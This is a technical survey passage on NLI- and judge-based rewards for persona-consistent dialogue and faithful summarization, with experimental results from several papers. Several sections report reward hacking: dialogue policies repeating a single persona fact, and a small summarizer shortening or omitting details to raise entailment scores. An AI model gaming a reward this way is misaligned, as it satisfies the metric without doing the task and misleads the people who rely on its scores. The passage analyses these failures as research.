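In 2025 and 2026, faithfulness rewards mostly moved from generated questions to sentence-level scorers, concept matching and checks of extracted claims. The claim-based reward of Jhaveri and colleagues keeps the most useful part of the QA approach, which is checking the summary against the source and the source against the summary. Its precision replaces questions generated from the summary, its recall replaces questions generated from the source, and it combines the two as QuestEval does. It needs no question generator and does not compare pairs of short answers, so it avoids several of the faults that Wang and colleagues counted, though claim extraction can still introduce errors.

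The change probably also reflects the growth of general-purpose language models. In 2020, researchers had large reading-comprehension datasets but only weak entailment classifiers for long documents, so it made sense to turn fact-checking into question answering. A model that can reliably answer 20 questions about an article can usually also judge directly whether the article supports a claim, with much less computation.

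## Rewards for persona-consistent dialogue

A summary should contain only what its source supports, but a good chat reply is often neutral towards every persona fact. For example, an agent asked what it had for dinner may have to make something up.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, ran an NLI classifier on the human replies in the PersonaChat test set. It labelled 48% of them as entailing a persona fact, 1% as contradicting one, and the rest as neutral towards all the facts. A reward that required entailment would therefore penalize about half of the human replies. Neutral replies are probably even more common in ordinary conversation, because the PersonaChat writers were told to play their personas.

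Penalizing only contradictions has a different weakness, because an agent can avoid the penalty by never talking about itself. The designer therefore has to decide how much to reward the agent simply for mentioning its persona.

### Dialogue NLI

General-purpose entailment classifiers did badly on chat. One trained on Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption dataset labelled 47% of chat sentence pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Welleck and colleagues therefore built Dialogue NLI from PersonaChat. It has 310,110 training pairs, divided almost equally between the three labels. Most consist of an utterance and a persona sentence, and most of the rest consist of two persona sentences.

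Nobody labelled the training pairs one by one. Crowdworkers summarized each of 10,832 persona sentences as a *triple*, such as (i, have_pet, dog) for "I have a pet dog". Software then attached the triple to utterances by speakers with that persona sentence, provided that the utterance contained the last item ("dog") or was worded very similarly. Rules turned the triples into labels:

| Label | Rule | Example pair |
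| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Both sentences have the same triple | "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" / "i like to play chess" |
| Neutral | The triples concern independent facts, or one sentence has no triple | "how are you today?" / "i drink espresso" |
| Contradiction | The triples have opposite relations, incompatible values or different numbers | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" / "i have a brother and four sisters" |

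Entailment here means roughly that two sentences express the same fact, so its direction matters less than it does for summaries.

The rules sometimes assign the wrong label. Three people checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them confirmed the label for three quarters of the pairs. The best classifier that Welleck and colleagues tried, ESIM, matched 92.5% of the confirmed labels and 88.2% of all the test labels, so it must also have matched about 75% of the unconfirmed ones. It had evidently learned some of the rules' mistakes, and a reward based on such a classifier can pass them on to the policy.

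### Reranking candidate replies

Welleck and colleagues first used the classifier to choose between replies, without retraining the dialogue model. Their model gives a score to each of a set of existing human utterances and would normally pick the highest. The classifier compares every candidate with every persona fact, and the score $s_i$ of candidate *i* becomes

$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

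Here $c_i$ is the classifier's highest confidence in a contradiction, or zero if it detects none, and $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the first and *k*-th candidates. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$, so a top candidate with $c_i = 1$ drops to tenth place. Neutral and entailing candidates keep their scores.

The test conversations were designed to make contradictions more likely. Each list of 31 candidate replies contained the real one, ten that entailed a persona fact, ten that contradicted it and ten random ones. For facts about what the speaker has, such as pets, the model's first choice was a contradiction 32.5% of the time before reranking and 9.0% after. The rate fell from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes.

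This test favours the method because the same rules labelled both the classifier's training data and the contradictions among the test candidates. People who chatted with the model saw a smaller improvement. Across 100 conversations with each version, they marked 23% of its utterances as contradictions without reranking and 19% with it. A statistical correction for strict and lenient raters changed these figures to 25% and 16%.

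Reranking needs a good candidate to choose. To change what the model writes, the classifier has to take part in training.

### Two ways to combine the facts

Song and colleagues appear to have been the first to train a dialogue generator on an NLI reward. Let $E_i$ and $C_i$ be the probabilities that a reply entails and contradicts fact *i*. Their reward takes the highest value of each:

$$R = 0.6\left(\max_i E_i - \max_j C_j\right) + 0.4\,N$$

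*N* is the probability that a person wrote the reply, according to a second classifier called the naturalness module. This module learns to tell human replies from the policy's and continues to train as the policy improves, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the module's earlier errors. The NLI classifier stays fixed because new replies have no entailment labels.

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, average over all *m* facts instead:

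$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i - \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i$$

They set $\beta = 2$, so a contradiction costs twice as much as an entailment earns. The full reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- Persona consistency ($R_1$) has a weight of 0.40.
- Topical coherence, the similarity between the reply and the previous message, has a weight of 0.16.
- Fluency, based on how probable a language model trained on PersonaChat finds the reply, has a weight of 0.22.
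- A term that falls when the reply repeats words has a weight of 0.22.

To compare the maximum with the mean, suppose the persona has four facts: "I have two dogs", "I work as a nurse", "I live in Ohio" and "I go hiking". The other speaker asks, "How was your weekend?" The table gives the consistency part of each reward, assuming a perfect classifier that returns only 0 or 1.

| Reply | Facts entailed | Facts contradicted | Maximum | Mean, β = 2 |
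| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Quiet, thanks. How was yours?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I walked my two dogs." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "I took my two dogs hiking here in Ohio after my shift as a nurse." | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I took my two dogs hiking here in Ohio after my shift as a waiter." | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "I stayed in. I don't have any pets." | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| "I stayed in. I don't have any pets here in Texas." | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

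The mean gives the reply that packs in the whole persona four times the reward of the more natural reply about the dogs. The reply with the wrong job gets the same reward as the reply about the dogs, because its three correct facts outweigh its one contradiction even though contradictions count double. The maximum gives no extra reward for additional facts, but it also adds no penalty for a second contradiction. Both rules give the polite neutral reply a lower reward than a mention of the dogs, so both encourage the policy to talk about its persona.

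The other terms weaken these incentives. Mesgar and colleagues also limited replies to 20 tokens, and their generator has a filter that blocks direct copying from the persona.

### Results with the maximum

Song and colleagues used a small recurrent network as the policy and first trained it on two million pairs of film and television subtitles. Each complete reply gets only one reward, so they judged individual words by letting the policy finish the reply in five different ways and averaging the rewards. They mixed in ordinary likelihood training because the reward alone made training unstable.

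A third NLI classifier, not used in training, scored the results. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human replies, so lower is better. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| System | Replies that entail a fact (%) | Replies that contradict a fact (%) | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
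| Same generator, no reward | 13.23 | 12.08 | 34.5 | 8.2 |
| Naturalness reward only | 14.01 | 11.32 | 32.3 | 10.8 |
| Consistency reward only | 17.13 | 7.19 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Both rewards | 19.07 | 5.56 | 29.9 | 12.8 |
| DeepCopy (can copy from the persona) | 14.62 | 12.17 | 42.8 | 8.6 |
| Transformer | 14.20 | 9.00 | 28.1 | 15.1 |
| Human replies | 48.00 | 1.16 | – | – |

With both rewards, the policy contradicted its persona less than half as often as the same generator without them. It also had a higher entailment rate than DeepCopy and a lower contradiction rate than the Transformer, the best competing systems on those measures. The accuracy of the reward classifier had little effect. With a classifier that was 81% accurate on Dialogue NLI instead of 89%, the policy reached 18.71% entailment and 5.93% contradiction.

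The third classifier is only partly independent, because it was also trained on Dialogue NLI and may share that dataset's mistakes. The counting rule also hides some contradictions, because a reply that entails one fact and contradicts another counts only as entailing. The reply about the waiter in the example above would therefore count as a success. A policy that mentions its persona more often will probably write more of these mixed replies, so the true fall in contradictions may be smaller than the table shows.

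Human evaluation of consistency was inconclusive because the judges labelled most of the sampled replies neutral, leaving too few others to show a significant difference between systems. Song and colleagues instead asked the judges to check the third classifier. Five judges scored 150 reply-fact pairs from each of its three categories on a scale from 0 (definite contradiction) to 4 (definite entailment). More than half of the pairs that the classifier labelled entailment averaged at least 2.5, which the researchers interpreted as likely entailment. The judges therefore agreed with the classifier on most of these pairs, but may have disagreed on many others.

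The judges also rated the overall quality of 100 replies per system from 0 to 2. The policy with both rewards averaged 1.20, and the Transformer averaged 1.12. A score of 0 could mean a contradiction, an irrelevant reply or broken grammar, so these ratings don't measure consistency alone.

### Results with the mean

Mesgar and colleagues started from a stronger model, a version of GPT fine-tuned on PersonaChat that had come second in the human evaluation of a 26-team competition. They trained it further for one epoch (one pass through the data) with an actor-critic method. Seven people judged 100 replies from the model before this training and 100 from the model after it, for the same conversations.

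| Judged by | Training | Consistent (%) | Contradicting (%) | Neutral (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Supervised | 43.7 | 17.7 | 38.6 |
| People | Reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| Classifier | Supervised | 11.1 | 1.8 | 87.0 |
| Classifier | Reinforcement learning | 14.8 | 1.8 | 83.4 |

The contradiction rate fell by 3.7 points in human judgments but barely changed in the classifier's (1.82% to 1.75%). People judged each reply against the whole persona, while the classifier's percentages count pairs of one reply and one fact. A persona has four or five facts, so if each contradictory reply conflicts with only one of them, 1.82% of pairs corresponds to between 7% and 9% of replies. This is still about half the rate that people reported. Part of the remaining difference may come from replies that contradict the earlier conversation, which the judges were told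 to consider but the classifier did not receive as input.

With 100 conversations, a fall of 3.7 points amounts to fewer than four replies, which is weak evidence. It is also a net figure. Based on the breakdown that Mesgar and colleagues give, training removed contradictions amounting to about 13 percentage points and introduced new ones amounting to nearly 10. When asked about hobbies in one conversation, the trained policy replied "i like to go to church to sing with my wife", although according to its persona it doesn't believe in God and its wife has left.

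Among replies that touched on the persona, the share contradicting it fell from 29% before training to 21% afterwards according to the human labels, and from 14% to 11% according to the classifier. The total number of contradictions changed little because more replies touched on the persona after training, which offset the lower rate.

The judges rated the replies' coherence, grammar and lack of repetition at 3.33 out of 5 before training and 3.50 after, so overall quality did not drop.

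### The consistency reward on its own

Both groups tested what happens without the other terms. In Song and colleagues' results, the consistency reward alone reduced contradictions from 12.08% to 7.19%, but perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3 and variety fell by more than a third. Adding the naturalness reward fixed both problems and further improved consistency. Human replies rarely contradict the persona and often mention it, so learning to sound like them may also improve consistency.

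The policy of Mesgar and colleagues failed more visibly. Given the single fact "i like hunting", it answered both "how are you" and a question about hobbies with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting". An agent with a fuller persona that included repairing aircraft repeatedly said that it fixes airplanes, whatever the other speaker's message was about. The consistency reward doesn't depend on the previous message or penalize repetition, so these replies can score well even if the classifier correctly recognizes the fact in them.

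The researchers also trained with each of the other terms alone and scored the results on held-out conversations. The last column measures word overlap with the human reply.

| Reward | Repeated words (%) | Entailed pairs (%) | Contradicted pairs (%) | Overlap with human reply (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency only | 36.2 | 34.0 | 1.36 | 16.3 |
| Topic only | 13.4 | 12.2 | 1.42 | 16.1 |
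| Fluency only | 12.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 12.8 |
| No repetition only | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 17.9 |
| All four | 9.6 | 14.1 | 1.32 | 20.8 |

The policy trained only for fluency, which almost never mentioned its persona, had the lowest contradiction rate. The consistency reward produced by far the most entailment, but only slightly fewer contradictions than the topic reward. The contradiction rate among non-neutral pairs is again more informative. It was 4% with the consistency reward alone, 9% with all four terms and 10% with the topic reward alone. The consistency reward therefore does teach the policy to state its facts correctly, though a policy can easily achieve this by repeating one correct fact.

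Mesgar and colleagues chose the reward weights by overlap with human replies, and the chosen mixture produced less than half the entailment that the consistency reward could produce alone. That was probably the right decision, because nearly all the extra entailment was useless in conversation.

### Training on recorded conversations

A policy that never generates its own replies during training cannot drift into such nonsense while it learns. Shea and Yu (2023) applied this idea in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed collection of replies, each with a reward attached. They matched the sentence pairs in Dialogue NLI to their original PersonaChat conversations to get about 42,000 replies. A reply gets a reward of +1 if it entails a given persona fact and −1 if it contradicts it. They left out neutral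 replies, whose reward would be zero.

People wrote all these replies, so even the contradictory ones are fluent. Training uses the dataset's labels instead of running a classifier on new text, but it inherits the labelling rules' mistakes. Shea and Yu also used an NLI classifier to filter the data.

The difficulty is that the policy did not write the replies. Standard theory corrects for this with an *importance weight*, the probability of the reply under the policy divided by its probability under whatever process produced the data. That second probability is unknown for human writers. The update for a reply *y* in context *x* is

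$$w \; r \; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where *r* is the reward and *w* the weight. Shea and Yu compared two approximations:

| Method | Weight of an entailing reply | Weight of a contradicting reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOLD | The policy's probability | The policy's probability |
| VaRMI (their own method) | 1 | The policy's probability |

GOLD, an existing method, treats all recorded replies as equally likely to have been written. It therefore gives little weight to good replies that the policy is unlikely to produce, though the policy could learn most from these. VaRMI gives every good reply full weight because it assumes that supervised training has already made the policy similar to the human writers. In both methods, a contradictory reply gets less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, so training does not keep lowering the probability of replies that are already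 unlikely.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, for about 36 hours on two graphics processors. On held-out replies, GOLD reduced the probability of both contradicting and entailing replies, but reduced it more for contradicting ones. VaRMI made entailing replies slightly more probable and contradicting replies much less probable. Ninety people then chatted with the bots, 30 with each version, and rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

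| Model | Contradiction ranked first (%) | How well it represented its persona | Conversation quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 3 | 30.6 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 19.9 | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 20.3 | 3.97 | 3.33 |

The first column uses the 31-candidate test from Welleck and colleagues. Both methods removed about a third of the contradictions, but one in five of their top choices was still contradictory. Reranking had achieved lower contradiction rates on similar tests, but with a different dialogue model and a classifier that helped choose each response.

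GOLD's bot got the best persona rating and the worst quality rating, and users' comments explain why. Several said that it ignored them and talked only about its persona, as if reading from a script. One user learned that the bot was a devout Catholic and asked how often it went to confession. The bot, whose favourite food was pizza, answered, "Every time i eat pizza". Users were rating how well the bot *represented* its persona, which rewards this behaviour more than rating how well it avoided contradictions would.

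VaRMI improved both ratings, but the evidence is weaker. Its gains are statistically significant only after correcting for strict and lenient raters, which is hard to do reliably because each person rated just one conversation. VaRMI did not eliminate the fixation either. One VaRMI bot apologized for bringing up ice cream again, promised to be more careful, and asked about the colour of the ice cream in its next reply.

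Shea and Yu also trained a version with ordinary *online* reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new replies, following the design of Song and colleagues. This version ranked a contradiction first 31.2% of the time, which was no improvement on the original bot. The result is not a fair test of the earlier method, since Shea and Yu left out the naturalness module, because it can reduce consistency, and used a classifier trained on MultiNLI instead of Dialogue NLI.

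### Large language models as judges

Since 2025, large language models have begun to replace the NLI classifier, and longer character descriptions have replaced the four or five short facts. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the policy plays a person, such as a therapist's patient or a teacher's student, so that another AI system can practise with it. Ordinary chat models drift out of these roles. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words.

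Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores. The main one, *prompt-to-line consistency*, is the share of the policy's lines that a judge finds consistent with its description *P*:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if line $r_t$ fits the description and 0 if not. The second score checks each line against the speaker's earlier lines. It can catch the agent who invents a cat called Tom and later denies having pets, a mistake that no persona fact reveals. The third is a QA-based score. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the description, and the policy answers them at different points in the conversation. Because the policy can reread its description while answering, it may give the right answers even after contradicting them in the conversation.

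The judge is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the policy is the 8-billion version. The researchers used the first score as the reward and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Each line gets its own reward, and the policy has the whole conversation so far as context. They report that the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These are presumably relative gains. In an earlier test, the untrained model averaged 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 on the three tasks, which would put the trained policy at about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. PPO also beat supervised fine-tuning and an offline method, and the score stayed high in long conversations.

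These scores are near the maximum, but the judge that assigned them also provided the reward. The researchers tested on new conversations with existing personas, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar characters. People also rated ten of the trained policy's dialogues, and the researchers say these ratings support the reported improvement.

The judge agreed with people on 75% of open-ended lines, 90% of students' lines and 88% of patients' lines. People agreed with each other only 71% to 75% of the time on the same three tasks. The paper's text and tables give different values for chance-corrected agreement, but in both, people agreed with each other less than with the judge. Whether a line is consistent with a rich description is evidently a matter of opinion in many cases.

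The judge is instructed to check whether a line contradicts the character's description or is out of keeping with it, so neutral lines should pass. This removes the bonus for reciting facts that Song and colleagues and Mesgar and colleagues built in. However, the judge does not always follow this standard. Ethan, a 27-year-old character from Wisconsin who works on sustainability at a brewery, claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue, and the judge rightly rejected this. It then rejected his account of a cliff rescue partly because his description mentions no climbing experience, which is the standard for a summary. But it accepted his next claim, that he had worked with the same non-profit for more than five years, even though this continued the false story.

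The last mistake is easier to make because the judge scores each line in isolation, so it cannot detect when a line depends on an earlier invention or ignores a question. In another conversation, a character repeated her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth word for word. The judge flagged the line because she lives in West Virginia, but it did not penalize the copying. These examples come from the models before reinforcement learning, so they show what the reward overlooks but not whether the trained policy exploited it.

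Perfect consistency may also be the wrong target. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their reward may penalize justified changes. A simulated patient who never responds to therapy is as unrealistic as one who recovers within three sentences. A therapist system trained with unresponsive patients could learn that nothing it says has any effect.

*CustomerSim* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, describes a system called Character-R1 that uses GRPO to keep a reasoning model in character. It also notes that most reinforcement learning for personas still concerns fictional characters in games and role-play. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) addresses how to preserve a model's ability to play a persona when its training rewards automatically verifiable answers. The evaluation used questions written by GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges. A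 similar test of Abdulhai and colleagues' models, using judges other than the Llama model that supplied the reward, would show how much of the improvement remains.

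## Whether the gains come from copying or leaving things out

A summarizer can raise its faithfulness reward by copying from the article or leaving details out, much as a dialogue agent could satisfy a consistency reward by repeating one persona fact. Neither shortcut makes the summarizer better at putting an article into its own words.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a formula for the incentive to copy. If the reward is the share of sentences that the source supports, then

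$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the share of support among sentences in the model's own words, $s_c$ is the share among copied sentences, and $\rho$ is the proportion of sentences that are copied. In the human labels of the RAGTruth dataset, 12.2% of the model-worded sentences lack support, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that copies nothing gets a reward of 0.878, and one that copies everything gets 0.981. The reward rises by ten points while the model's own sentences stay as unreliable as before.

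The incentive to leave details out is similar. If a sentence contains three details, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole sentence has a 73% chance of being right. With two details the chance is 81%, and with one it is 90%.

### Coverage and density

The usual measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the article, marks that stretch as copied and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. For a summary *S* of |*S*| words with copied stretches *f*, each |*f*| words long,

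$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of words that belong to a copied stretch. Density is the average length of the stretch that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

An example source is "The Harlow museum closed on Monday after a fire and will reopen in June", and its summary is "A fire shut the Harlow museum on Monday". The copied stretches are "a fire", "the Harlow museum" and "on Monday", and "shut" is new. Coverage is (2 + 3 + 2) / 8 = 0.88, and density is (4 + 9 + 4) / 8 = 2.13. The table compares this summary with three others.

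| Summary | Lengths of copied stretches | Coverage | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire shuts Harlow museum until June | 1, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| A fire shut the Harlow museum on Monday | 2, 3, 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| The Harlow museum closed on Monday after a fire | 9 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| The museum will reopen on Monday after a fire in June | 1, 1, 2, 5, 2 | 1.00 | 3.18 |

The last summary is false even though every word comes from the source. Grusky and colleagues introduced density partly because copied words in a new order can convey something the article never reported.

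Coverage also counts an invented word the same way as a good paraphrase. If the first summary had "August" instead of "June", its coverage would be 0.50. Correcting the month raises coverage to 0.67, although this copying is harmless. Coverage will therefore rise somewhat when a policy stops inventing things, even if it rewords as freely as before.

### A control that copies equally much

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that three automatic faithfulness scores all tended to be higher for summarizers with higher coverage. A better score alone therefore can't distinguish more careful rewording from less rewording. They proposed a control:

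1. Sort the training examples by the coverage of their reference summaries and divide them into four groups.
2. Fine-tune the same pretrained summarizer, BART, separately on each group. This gives four control models that copy to different degrees, with no other help towards faithfulness.
3. Ask three people to judge whether the source supports each summary, using 200 articles per model.
4. Plot faithfulness against coverage and join the four points.

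A new system's *effective faithfulness* is its distance above or below this line at its own level of coverage.

One of the two datasets was Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The last two columns of the table come from drawing straight lines between the control points.

| System | Coverage (%) | Rated faithful (%) | Control at the same coverage (%) | Difference |
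| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, least copying | 50.25 | 71.83 | – | – |
| Control, second group | 60.57 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Control, third group | 73.64 | 86.67 | – | – |
| Control, most copying | 86.94 | 89.17 | – | – |
| Baseline (all training data) | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

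Loss Truncation drops the training examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Its coverage of 79.55 lies between those of the third and fourth control models, where faithfulness rises by 2.50 points over 13.30 points of coverage. Interpolating between them gives a control faithfulness of 86.67 + 5.91 × 2.50 / 13.30, or about 87.8, at the same coverage. Loss Truncation beats the baseline by 3.8 points but doesn't beat the control.

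DAE training learns only from the reference words that the DAE entailment check accepts, and it also falls short. The selector uses a classifier tuned on human ratings to pick the most reworded output that seems faithful from all four control models. None of these systems learned from a reward, so their results do not show how reinforcement learning would do on the same test.

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying, but the Gigaword results are less clear. The baseline lies 3.8 points below the line, and raising its coverage to that of Loss Truncation would add only about 0.6 points along this flat part of the curve. Something other than extra copying must account for the rest of the gain. It may be chance, since with 200 articles each rating has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points. It is safer to conclude that a plain summarizer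 trained on more heavily copied references would have done about as well.

The control may also be too strict when the references contain invented content. Invented words lower coverage, so the group with the highest coverage will tend to have the cleanest references, and its model benefits from both the high coverage and the clean references. Ladhak and colleagues avoided XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations, and CNN/Daily Mail because its references are mostly copied. They also tested WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, and there DAE training did rise above the line. But that comparison is hard to check, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of the WikiHow baseline's two numbers is coverage.

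Faithful rewording was usually possible. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human ratings to choose the most reworded faithful headline from the four control models, 98.0% of those chosen were faithful, at a coverage of only 63.55%. Durmus and colleagues had found something similar on CNN/Daily Mail, after excluding sentences copied whole or as a single stretch. In an older copying network's sentences, 13% of the three-word sequences were new, and people rated 70% of the sentences faithful. A summarizer built on BERT reworded more and made fewer errors, with 39% of its three-word sequences new and 95% of its sentences rated faithful.

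### Copying in entailment-trained summaries

No one has run this control on a summarizer trained with an entailment reward, but Roit and colleagues published enough figures for a rough version of it. The table repeats the human attribution ratings beside the measures of copying on XSum. CLIFF is the contrastive system they used for comparison.

| System | Coverage (%) | Density | Length (words) | Attribution (%) |
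| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 68.9 | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 72.1 | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 75.0 | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6 |
| CLIFF | 73.4 | 1.21 | 20.9 | 28.3 |

The most faithful model's coverage rose by 6.1 points and its attribution by 29. On the steeper parts of the Gigaword curve, each additional point of coverage is associated with 0.55 to 0.74 more points of faithfulness. At that rate, copying would explain roughly 3 to 5 of the 29 points.

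This estimate is rough because it applies a slope from headlines to longer summaries, which were written by different models and judged by different people. The coverage figures also aren't strictly comparable, because Roit and colleagues found copied stretches with a standard Python routine that matches only those appearing in the same order in both texts.

A better comparison would use XSum itself, and Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, provide one. They took a single BART model trained on XSum and changed how much it copied while it was writing. For every copied stretch of length |*f*|, they multiplied the summary's probability by

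$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

With *h* = 2, a copied stretch of two words halves the probability, and one of four words divides it by 16. Using the inverse, $1/\lambda_h$, turns the penalty into a bonus for copying. This method avoids the problem with cleaner training references because the model stays the same.

People judged 600 summaries at each setting. MINT is the paper's own measure of rewording, from 0% for pure copying to 100%.

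| Setting | MINT (%) | Density | Rated faithful (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong copying bonus (*h* = 1) | 55.8 | 5.8 | 53.7 |
| Moderate copying bonus (*h* = 2) | 74.5 | 3.0 | 51.7 |
| No change | 80.8 | 2.4 | 45.3 |
| Mild copying penalty (*h* = 4) | 84.0 | 2.2 | 43.7 |
| Strong copying penalty (*h* = 2) | 88.3 | 1.9 | 40.7 |

The moderate bonus raised density by a quarter and faithfulness by 6.4 points. The strong bonus more than doubled density but raised faithfulness by only 8.4 points. RLEF raised density by about a quarter, as the moderate bonus did, but raised attribution by 29 points.

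The two sets of ratings are not on the same scale. Dreyer and colleagues restored the article's original first sentence before collecting ratings, so details found only in that sentence counted as supported. They also measured density with a different matching procedure. Still, nothing in this curve suggests that a modest increase in copying could produce a gain as large as RLEF's.

CLIFF provides a second check, using the same raters and the same measure of copying. Its coverage is close to that of the best RLEF model and its copied stretches are longer, yet its attribution is only 28.3%. CLIFF is a smaller model, which may explain part of the difference, but copying that much evidently doesn't guarantee faithful summaries on XSum.

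Multiplying length by coverage gives about 15.0 copied words and 6.7 new ones in the average supervised summary, and about 13.3 copied and 4.4 new in the average RLEF summary. Coverage rose because the RLEF policy cut a larger share of the new words than of the copied ones. Some of the new words it cut presumably added invented details, which would fit the rise in attribution.

Copying also changed little on the other datasets. Coverage on TL;DR rose from 91.4% to 92.9%, and density on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 5.50 to 5.32. The early system with a reference-based entailment reward produced more new four-word sequences after training, but so did the version trained with ROUGE.

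Copying explains little of the 29-point gain. Dreyer and colleagues' comparison across datasets suggests that the rest could come from adding fewer unsupported details. They estimated how faithful each model would be at a MINT score of 50%, and got 56.7% for the XSum model and 84.4% for one trained on CNN/Daily Mail. The articles differ too, but much of this gap probably arises because XSum's references train a model to add unsupported details, and a bonus for copying doesn't correct this. An entailment reward penalizes those details directly.

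### What the policy leaves out

The drop in summary length from 21.7 to 17.7 words gives more reason to suspect omission than copying. To investigate, Roit and colleagues saved the policy every 4,000 training steps and compared its summaries of 200 articles. They examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between consecutive versions, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed".

| Change to the summary | Cases | Example |
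| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped a detail | 27 | Two people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people "arrested" |
| Changed the claim | 16 | An official who had called Boko Haram "no longer a threat" now denied that it carried out an attack |
| Reworded more broadly | 13 | Astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had now "returned to Earth" |
| Replaced a person or detail | 8 | The football manager's companion changed from Aaron Lennon to Gary Caldwell |

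Between 27 and 40 of the 60 summaries became less specific, either by dropping a detail or by using broader wording. The count is a range because some summaries changed in more than one way. Omission was a common way to pass the classifier, but many summaries changed their central claim instead.

The counts don't show which changes were improvements. The verdicts came from the classifier, which rejected only the new summary in the football example. In the manslaughter example, the revision also changed a boy's age from three to four, so the missing charge may not be what changed the classifier's verdict.

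The analysis also covers only the more conservative policy, with α = 0.2, whose test summaries were about a word and a half shorter than the supervised model's. The other policy's summaries were four words shorter, and their attribution improved far more. That improvement may have relied more on omission, but Roit and colleagues did not examine this policy's changes in the same way. They found that summaries generally became shorter as they weakened the KL penalty, which they attribute to the summaries including fewer details.

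With identical settings, summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed in length, but those from the 220-million-parameter model shrank to half the length of the references while their entailment scores rose. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it shows that shortening summaries can be enough to raise entailment scores.

They suggest two reasons why the larger models avoided it. A larger policy may be better at increasing the entailment reward while keeping the KL penalty low. A larger anchor model may also give lower probabilities to summaries that say too little, which would make the penalty more effective. For the small model's reported results at α = 0.1, they used a lower sampling temperature to keep training stable. Those summaries averaged 17.7 words.

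### When an omission is a fault

Human raters found the shorter RLEF summaries better at capturing the main idea, so the policy can't have been cutting content indiscriminately. On XSum, many of the details a supervised model adds are not supported by the article, so leaving them out improves the summary.

However, none of the rating questions covered whether something important was missing, so the ratings would hardly reflect the loss of a useful secondary detail. A bare statement of the main event would count as both salient and concise, and adding a true detail could only make it less concise.

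The salience ratings also depend partly on faithfulness. Raters were told to answer "no" if errors in key details made the main idea impossible to recover, so correcting such an error can raise the rating without adding any information.

If a summary contains an error, such as the wrong location for an event, the policy should correct it when the article includes the right information and delete it otherwise. An entailment reward can give both repairs the same score, and deletion is often easier to learn because it doesn't require finding the right answer.

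How much an omission matters also depends on the purpose of the text. A one-sentence news summary has to omit nearly everything, and readers can open the article. A discharge note that leaves out a drug allergy is dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. The recall term in Jhaveri and colleagues' clinical reward discourages such omissions. Ye and colleagues' preference training had no equivalent term, and it did lose details.

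### Copying and shortening in newer models

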